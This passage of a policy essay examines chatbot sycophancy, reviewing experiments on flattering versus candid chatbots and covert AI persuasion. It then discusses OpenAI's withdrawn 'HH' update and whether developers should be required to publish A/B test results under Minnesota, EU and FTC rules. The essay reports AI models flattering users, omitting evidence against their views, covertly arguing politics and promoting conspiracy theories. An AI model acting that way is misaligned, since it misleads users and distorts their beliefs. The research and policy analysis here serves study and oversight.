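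In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day workweek with one of four versions of a model: an ordinary one, two sycophantic ones, and an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. Participants' confidence dropped in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 percent with the ordinary one. People changed their opinions about 37 percent of the time, with no significant difference among the four versions. But with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

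The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot should compare using one with not using one. A developer choosing between two versions should compare them with each other, since releasing the more agreeable one may do harm even if both are better than nothing. If a candid chatbot would have talked a user out of a bad café plan and an agreeable one leaves the plan in place, the user is worse off with the agreeable one, but a comparison with no chatbot would not show this.

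Tasks also differ in what the chatbot can add. Conlon and Schwardmann's model had the full description of each problem and could point out considerations that people had missed. A chatbot that hears about a quarrel has only the user's version of events, so it has fewer facts to offset its flattery. In the number task, the chatbot controlled all the new evidence. An agreeable chatbot is therefore likely to be most misleading when either it or the user is the other's only source of facts.

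Several experiments also suggest that the selection of facts changes beliefs more than a flattering tone does. Rathje and colleagues traced the effect on extremity and certainty to one-sided facts, and the effect on enjoyment to validation. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that argued against people's conspiracy beliefs reduced them by a similar amount when researchers removed its instruction to persuade and let it provide only relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points, or 0.57 standard deviations, in that version. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect either.

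A model can stop overpraising a user's ideas and still leave out the evidence against them. A sycophancy score that counts compliments would then improve, even though the user's beliefs might be as distorted as before.

### Do users prefer sycophantic chatbots?

When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose, most chose the sycophantic chatbot. A separate group of 500 participants had a short conversation about a personal situation with each of three unlabeled chatbots, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

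Cheng and colleagues also found that people preferred the agreeable version. Participants rated its replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it for a later decision, a choice that had real consequences in the experiment.

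These results are compatible if approval rises as a chatbot moves from challenging to agreeable, then levels off or falls. Naveed and Fain's ratings fit this account. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary model, and the explicitly sycophantic versions scored no higher. The ordinary model was already quite agreeable. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, it ended with the right answer 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 81.9 percent for the objective version and 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic one.

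Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that developers may already be near the level of validation that users like best. They sent their experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average of those models. If they are right, developers would gain little approval by making their chatbots more flattering and could lose some by making them more candid.

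The purpose of the conversation may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had money at stake in many of their decisions, which gave them a reason to value good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about situations in their own lives, where feeling understood may be much of what they want. An experiment that offered the same range of chatbots for both purposes could test this explanation against the idea that approval peaks at a moderate level of agreement.

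It is also unclear whether people dislike disagreement itself or the way chatbots express it. The objective version in Naveed and Fain's experiment had instructions to be respectful, but participants rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. The prompts changed both agreement and tone, so the researchers cannot separate their effects. If people disliked the tone, a developer might be able to make a chatbot more candid without losing approval.

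Outsiders know much less about return visits. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would come back, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus to those who completed all 12 sessions. About 84 percent of people in the chatbot arms finished, and dropout did not differ significantly between arms, but the bonus gave people a reason to return even to a chatbot they disliked. Neither experiment therefore has a result comparable to the rise in daily return that OpenAI employees reported for HH.

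### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot can also influence people by arguing with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, whose estimate of a covert effect served above as a benchmark for sample size, compared covert and open persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

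Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equate to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate.

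The covert effect is small partly because not every participant raised economic policy. If only one in ten had, an average effect of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.34 among those who did, nearly as large as that of the open conversation. The average is still the better guide to the effect on society as a whole, since it includes people who never brought the subject up, but it may be far too low for someone who asks a chatbot about a policy every week.

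Some of the open conversation's advantage may also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, the effect of 0.36 would fall to 0.13 to 0.15, still about four times the covert effect. In the contest between AI and human persuaders described earlier, only about 15 percent remained after some months, which would leave 0.05, not much more than the covert effect.

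The experiment offers only limited reassurance about sycophancy. The covert chatbot argued against what people believed, while a sycophantic one supports it. The covert chatbot could also argue only when a single topic came up, whereas a sycophantic chatbot can agree whenever a user reveals an opinion, a plan or a grievance. Agreement could therefore have a larger total effect than covert argument because chances to agree come up more often. On the other hand, people may have little room to become surer of what they already think.

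### What this means for a live test

These experiments give developers good reason not to treat approval as a measure of accuracy. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the AI that promoted the theories more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked them, and they trusted AI more afterward. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the students rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent noticed no difference between them. A live test that recorded only ratings would have favored the misleading AI in the first case and found a tie in the second.

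Approval and accuracy need not conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants gave lower ratings to the more sycophantic model, which also did less to offset their initial leaning. They may have noticed that it told them little they hadn't already thought of. People find it much harder to notice when an adviser omits a fact they have never heard, so ratings are more trustworthy when users can check the advice against another source.

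For developers, this suggests testing a more candid version than the current one, as well as more agreeable ones. If approval has leveled off around today's models, making a chatbot somewhat more flattering may change little, and developers could wrongly conclude that sycophancy is harmless. The larger differences have appeared in comparisons with chatbots that push back. Developers could also use Conlon and Schwardmann's measure, counting how often replies raise arguments for and against what the user already favors. They could do this from conversation logs, without waiting for survey answers.

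It is uncertain whether these effects are as large in ordinary use. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models had a clear persuasive effect when researchers told them to argue for a side, but it detected no effect in ordinary informational conversations. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade, in a more complicated pattern than simple agreement with the user would produce. Results from a written chat about politics may therefore not apply to a voice assistant, or to advice about a café.

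Ordinary users also choose when to consult a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people do so mainly where it misleads them, which would make matters worse. Participants asked for the chatbot in tasks where they later found it more useful, not in those where it was more polarizing. People who used AI at least weekly were pulled further from their first leaning than others, the opposite of what we would expect if heavy users were especially easy to flatter. The sample of 1,500 is too small to study the rare users who become delusional.

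A study lasting a few weeks also can't reproduce a long relationship with one product. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every session, yet people assigned the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. ChatGPT can retain what users tell it between sessions, which could strengthen that feeling or give the chatbot the facts it needs to disagree.

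## Whether developers should publish their test results

Outside experiments can't replace developers' own tests, but developers decide what the public learns about those tests. For example, OpenAI published A/B figures showing that GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o, but it has never published the results of the HH test.

### The case for publication

A developer's tests are the best available evidence of how a chatbot's manner affects ordinary users, because only the developer can randomly assign those users to different versions. Even a test that measured only return visits would be useful to outsiders. If OpenAI published how much HH increased daily return visits, people could judge how much the company had to gain from a flattering model.

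Without developers' test results, researchers have to look for people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore and colleagues could recruit participants only through channels with limited public reach, although companies' publications point to many more cases. The researchers ask companies to share anonymized records of harmful events with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that could serve as early warnings, and to publish their safety experiments in peer-reviewed venues, whatever the results.

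Publication also matters for what political scientists call output legitimacy, the standing a decision-maker earns from the results of its decisions. An elected government can also earn standing from its election, even when its policies fail. ChatGPT's users did not elect the people who decide how it talks to them, so OpenAI has to rely more on results. After the rollback, OpenAI said it places "a significant weight on aligning model values with people's welfare".

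If that weight makes a difference, people are better off with the version OpenAI chose than with another. The number of ChatGPT users can't show this, because people also use products that harm them. A treatment effect on something users care about could show it, but outsiders can't check the effect unless OpenAI publishes it. OpenAI has endorsed disclosure in general, promising in its framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, as Georgetown Law quotes it, to "share our learnings so that society can make well-informed choices".

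Voluntary publication doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can choose which tests to release. Suppose a new version really raises users' false confidence by 2 points, and the developer tests it ten times, each with a standard error of 1 point (the typical size of the error due to chance). A result must be at least 1.96 points to be statistically significant, so about half the tests will find no significant effect. If the developer publishes only those and reports each figure accurately, the published results will average about 1.2 points, and readers could reasonably conclude that the version is harmless.

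OpenAI has been more open than this hypothetical developer, since it published GPT-5.1 Instant's weaker results on emotional reliance. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI dropped sycophancy scores from its system cards because the scores got worse or for some other reason.

### What Facebook published and Meta did not

In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds for a week. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations.

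Although the effect was small, users and ethicists condemned Facebook for trying to alter people's moods without asking them, and the journal published an expression of concern about consent. Later that year, Facebook set up an internal panel to review its research.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, defended the experiment, arguing that Facebook's ordinary feed also selected which posts people saw and that nobody knew how that selection affected them. In July 2014, Meyer and several colleagues warned in *Nature* that the condemnation would lead companies to do such research in secret. She later used the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to see a test as riskier than imposing one of the policies it compares.

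*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence for this from 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it on their badges, hang it on the wall, or randomly assign patients to the two methods to see which works better. Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than simply adopting either method.

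Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) dispute how general this aversion is. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike the worst option it tests. If they are right, a developer that compares two acceptable chatbots has little to fear from publishing the results, but one that gives some users a chatbot it suspects is harmful can expect justified criticism. If Meyer is right, revealing even a harmless test could damage the company.

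In 2020 Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", a study of what happened when people deactivated Facebook. The study became public through a lawsuit that US school districts brought against Meta and other social media companies. According to the plaintiffs' filings, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the findings, and that a staff member compared keeping quiet to the conduct of tobacco companies.

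Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That objection could be serious, since people who deactivate Facebook know they have done so and may report feeling better because they have heard that social media is bad for them. The plaintiffs also chose which documents to quote. But publishing the study would have let outside researchers judge the method. Academics working with Meta later ran a larger deactivation experiment around the 2020 election and published it in 2025. They found that leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state slightly, by about 0.06 standard deviations.

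Facebook faced immediate condemnation when it published a test result showing a tiny effect, while Meta kept a more troubling result to itself and avoided public criticism over it for about five years. A chatbot developer concerned only with its reputation would conclude from these cases that it should keep its results private. A rule requiring every developer to publish would change this, because no company would stand out for doing so.

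### Trade secrets and privacy

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argues in its challenge to a Minnesota disclosure law that forcing companies to expose trade secrets limits competition and takes their property without just compensation (NetChoice, 2025). Paul Taske, its associate director of litigation, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that publishing algorithms could also help bad actors (*‘Speech-police regime’*, 2025).

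This objection is strong for the details of training but weak for most test results. A rival could copy the model's manner if it knew the weight of each reward signal in HH, but not if it knew only that HH raised daily return by half a percentage point. The result might still suggest that training on users' approval is profitable, so a developer could reasonably ask to delay publication. A six-month delay would remove much of the result's commercial value, since OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's default model so often.

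Privacy is a weaker objection to publishing the results of A/B tests, because an average over 100,000 people reveals nothing about any one of them. The risk is greater when a developer reports rare outcomes in small groups. If a table shows that three users in a small country had signs of mania, their acquaintances might recognize them. To prevent this, the developer can leave out any group with fewer than, say, 100 affected people, or combine it with a larger one.

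People can sometimes be identified from what they write in conversations, even without their names. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their participants' logs and still decided not to release them in full. Developers should therefore publish only the totals and let researchers who need the conversations work with them in a secure system that records who looked at what.

### Misreading and misuse

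Publishing many tests guarantees that some harmless changes will look harmful. Suppose a developer publishes 10,000 tests of changes that have no effect on users. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about 500 will appear to have an effect, and about 250 of those will look harmful. A journalist or lawyer could pick the worst and present it as evidence of harm. With 100 tests, only two or three would look harmful by chance, and the developer could repeat those to check the results.

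Readers may also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real effect because it looks small. The experts quoted by Sigerson and colleagues said the effect of a ranking change on daily social media use can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the remaining effect halves every 30 days, only about 15 percent of the total is visible after seven days (1 − 0.5^(7/30) ≈ 0.15). A gain of 0.6 percentage points in the first week could then become a gain of 4 points. Novelty can also inflate early results, so one platform ignores the first few days of its tests.

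These are good reasons to publish more about each test. Readers can avoid the worst mistakes if the record states the test's main outcome, length, daily results and margin of error. Developers can also explain why they trust or doubt a number, since staff often know something the statistics leave out, such as how a new version differs from those in earlier tests.

Some results could help people who want to manipulate others. If a developer published the system prompt that made users most confident in a false belief, a scammer could copy it. But scammers can already learn from academics, who regularly publish which instructions make a chatbot persuasive. The greater danger comes from techniques that work only at a developer's scale or that outsiders have not discovered. A developer could publish the size of an effect, describe the change in general terms ("the new version agreed with users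 more often"), and show the exact prompt only to approved researchers.

Developers may also have less to reveal about persuasion than this objection assumes. On April 15, 2025, nine days before HH's release, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework that dropped mass manipulation from the risks it covers before a model's release, according to Georgetown Law.

### Would developers stop measuring?

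A duty to publish could discourage developers from learning anything embarrassing. Suppose a survey of users' beliefs costs $200,000 and would lead to product improvements worth $1 million. The survey has a 10 percent chance of revealing harm, in which case publication would cost the developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss from publication is $2 million, more than the survey's $800,000 net benefit, so a developer that cares only about money will skip the survey.

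But secrecy does not remove this incentive, because internal research can come out in court. If a harmful result has a one in two chance of becoming public without a disclosure rule, the expected loss is still $1 million, and the developer will still skip the survey. Developers have reason to fear this exposure. *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which defends Minnesota in a separate case, argues that social media companies assured the public that their platforms were safe although their own internal studies showed otherwise. If the plaintiffs describe Project Mercury correctly, the company behind it stopped measuring even though it had no duty to publish.

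The remedy is to require developers to measure these effects as well as publish the results. Drug makers can't avoid bad news by not running trials, because US regulators won't approve a new drug without them. A law could require AI developers above a certain size to count sycophantic replies in both arms of any test of a new model, and to survey a random sample of users about their beliefs before and after major changes.

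If developers had to test how their chatbots affect users' beliefs and publish the results, they could comply by asking vague questions that rarely detect anything. An independent body should therefore write the questions and set the minimum sample size. Some developers would still consider the testing a waste of money, and for a small company they might be right. The requirement makes sense only for chatbots with very large audiences, because detecting small effects on beliefs takes so many people.

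### What the law requires in December 2026

No law appears to require OpenAI to publish ChatGPT's A/B tests. Minnesota has a similar rule, but it was written for social media. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to post a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including the conditions and some of the results. Those results must cover how much people viewed or engaged with content that users consider high or low quality, content that does or doesn't match their stated preferences, and content that violates the platform's policies.

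The Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions* probably excludes ChatGPT from its definition of a social media platform. A platform must let people create, share and view user-generated content for a substantial purpose such as social interaction or personal networking, and most ChatGPT conversations are private. The statute also exempts internet search providers. Meta's AI characters are a closer case because people talk to them on Instagram, a social media platform. The statute defines content broadly enough that the characters' replies might qualify, but no court appears to have decided this.

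Even if the law covered ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to disclose only part of a test like HH's. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks arguably show which replies users consider high or low quality, so OpenAI might have to report how those clicks changed, but it would not have to report changes in users' beliefs. The law also counts only users in Minnesota toward its threshold of 1,000. One of its definitions suits chatbots well because it bars companies from counting time spent on a platform as evidence of a user's preferences.

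The law took effect on July 1, 2025, the day after NetChoice sued to block it. Besides the trade-secret claim, NetChoice argues that the law forces companies to speak, uses vague terms, and imposes a worldwide burden. Attorney General Keith Ellison replied that companies had tested addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". NetChoice's summary of the case lists no ruling. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* amended the statute in 2026 but kept the clause on experiments. MinneSlate's *HF3980* (2026) describes another bill, whose topics include disclosing holdouts and independent audits. Legislators introduced it in March and referred it to a committee, and MinneSlate lists no further action.

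The free-speech argument could succeed. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in X Corp. v. Bonta that a California law requiring platforms to report how they moderate content probably violated the First Amendment. That law required companies to report how they define contested categories such as hate speech. The number of people in a test and the change in return visits are plainer facts, so a narrow law on test results would be more likely to survive a challenge than one that requires a company to explain its judgments.

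European law instead gives regulators and approved researchers access to information that the public can't see. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT belongs to this group as a "very large online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. ChatGPT could be exempt from Minnesota's law if a court also considered it a search provider.

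Under Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, regulators can require a company to explain the design, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. They can also require it to give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and commit to publishing their findings free of charge. The detailed rules came into force on October 29, 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*, a notice from CRC, Bulgaria's communications regulator.

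Tech Policy Press' *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA* notes that an explanatory passage in the draft rules names A/B tests, and predicts that platforms will object on grounds of privacy or intellectual property. Each company must list the kinds of data it holds, but under the European Commission's final regulation these lists need not be complete and do not limit what researchers may request. OpenAI could therefore not avoid a request by leaving A/B tests off its list. Companies can still ask for changes to a request on the grounds of protecting trade secrets or the security of their service.

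It is unclear whether these duties cover ordinary conversation as well as web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, a fraction of its users there, and that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Commission gave that view some support when it called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web" (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). If the same model handles both chat and search, making it more agreeable changes the search service too.

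Even a broad reading may not cover the HH test. OpenAI ran it more than 20 months before the duties begin, may not have kept the data, and has not said whether any of the users were in the EU. A researcher would also have to show that a test of a withdrawn model helps explain a systemic risk. Tests of current models would be easier to obtain.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information that companies would not publish. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release, with a particular focus on children and teenagers. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. A similar FTC study of social media and video companies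 took almost four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the report in September 2024.

The FTC's 2026 investigation may be more serious for the companies. In October, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. HH's withdrawal could count as a safety incident, but the subpoenas' exact terms are not public. The public will probably learn what the companies handed over only if the FTC brings a case, reaches a settlement or issues a report.

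Lawsuits can also make test results public. People who sue OpenAI over a suicide or a delusion can demand its internal documents, including test results if a judge considers them relevant. Courts usually let companies mark sensitive documents as confidential, so the public sees them only if someone files them in court and a judge unseals them, as happened with Project Mercury. A case that settles early may reveal nothing. The suits against OpenAI do not appear to have made the HH results public.

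Courts can also order developers to hand over conversations. In November 2025, a judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers' lawyers and experts could examine them, but the public could not. A similar order in a case about sycophancy could let experts count flattering replies, but they could not measure how a change to the model affected flattery unless they also knew which version each user had.

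### A one-page record of the HH test

A standard record would specify what developers disclose about each test. The table below shows such a record for the HH test, based on OpenAI's postmortem and what employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Field | Public | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | HH and a handful of other candidates | The control version, the system prompts, and how the candidates differed |
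| Users | "A small number" | The number in each arm, their countries, and whether they paid |
| Duration | Before the rollout began on April 24, 2025 | The start and end dates |
| Metrics | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, including daily return | The main metric and the result needed for a launch |
| Effects | Users seemed to like HH and, according to employees, were more likely to return daily | The size of each effect, its margin of error, daily results, and the share of users who disliked HH |
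| Other checks | Offline evaluations "generally looked good" | The scores |
| Expert objections | Some testers said HH felt slightly off; employees recall a discussion of sycophancy | The number of testers who objected, their exact words, and who read them |
| Decision | Launch, because of positive signals from test users | Who approved it and what they knew |
| Follow-up | Withdrawal from April 28, 2025 | Any later analysis of the test data, including a count of flattering replies |

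The public half of the table shows roughly what happened, but the missing half contains nearly everything needed to judge the decision to withdraw HH. If HH had only a tiny effect on whether users returned daily, OpenAI gave up very little by withdrawing it. If the effect was large, the withdrawal is better evidence that the company cared about something besides engagement. The daily results and the share of users who disliked HH would help explain why the test results differed from the public's reaction.

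OpenAI could publish most of the missing numbers without revealing how it trained HH. The dates, the number of users, the effects and their margins of error would fit in a short paragraph. Naming the person who approved the launch is more sensitive, but a job title would be enough to show who was responsible. The training differences and system prompts are most likely to contain trade secrets, so OpenAI could share them with approved researchers under a nondisclosure agreement.

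One of Georgetown Law's open questions is how OpenAI told users that they had received replies that validated their doubts or fueled their anger. A test record would normally omit this information. OpenAI explained the problem in public posts, but someone who took HH's advice about a café that weekend may never have read them. A record of a withdrawn version should include whether the developer contacted the people who used it.

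### Three rules compared

A rule requiring developers to publish every A/B test would make it hard for them to release only their successes. But a large platform can run 10,000 or more experiments a year. At 20 minutes per record, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read 10,000 records, more than a year and a half of full-time work. Software could search them, but most would concern matters such as the color of a button, and a developer could give an important test a vague description. Publishing every test would also expose more trade secrets than a narrower rule would.

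A narrower rule would cover only tests of behavior policies. If OpenAI tested five candidates for each of GPT-4o's five major updates, the rule would have produced 25 records in about a year, few enough for outsiders to read. Smaller changes to system prompts would add more, perhaps many more.

Deciding which tests to include is difficult. OpenAI could have described HH as an update to improve science and coding, since those were among its aims. The rule should therefore depend on how the versions being tested differ, not on what the developer says the change is for. A test would count if two groups of users could get different replies to the same message because of the model, the system prompt or the choice between models. This would include a test of OpenAI's router but leave out a test of a new menu.

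The remaining option is confidential reporting to a regulator. This protects trade secrets and lets the regulator receive warnings within days and compare results across companies. But the public would have to trust the regulator's judgment without seeing the evidence, so confidential reporting adds little to a developer's output legitimacy. It also protects people only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to read the reports, which could number in the thousands.

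| Rule | Records per year for one large developer | What the public would know about HH | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every test | 10,000 or more | The full record, if someone found it | Too much to read, and the most trade secrets exposed |
| Publish tests of behavior policies | Perhaps 25 to several hundred | The full record | Disputes over which tests count |
| Report confidentially to a regulator | Any number | Only what the regulator released | The public cannot check the regulator |

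The narrower publication rule is the best of the three for judging a developer's priorities, but it works too slowly to protect people from a harmful version. Confidential reporting can provide that protection. A sensible law would require large developers to measure sycophancy in their tests, promptly tell a regulator about any version they withdraw for harmful behavior, and publish a record of each behavior test within six months of launching or rejecting the version tested. Vetted researchers could see the underlying data in the meantime.

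Even if such a law worked as intended, developers would spend money on surveys, some harmless tests would attract bad publicity, and companies might run fewer small experiments. Running fewer experiments could be harmful, because a developer that avoids testing may release changes to everyone without knowing what they do. To discourage this, the law should also require a record for any change to a model's behavior that reaches more than, say, a million users without a test. Under these rules, OpenAI would have told a regulator about HH within days of the rollback and published the test record by late October 2025, more than a month before Altman told staff to make better use of user signals.
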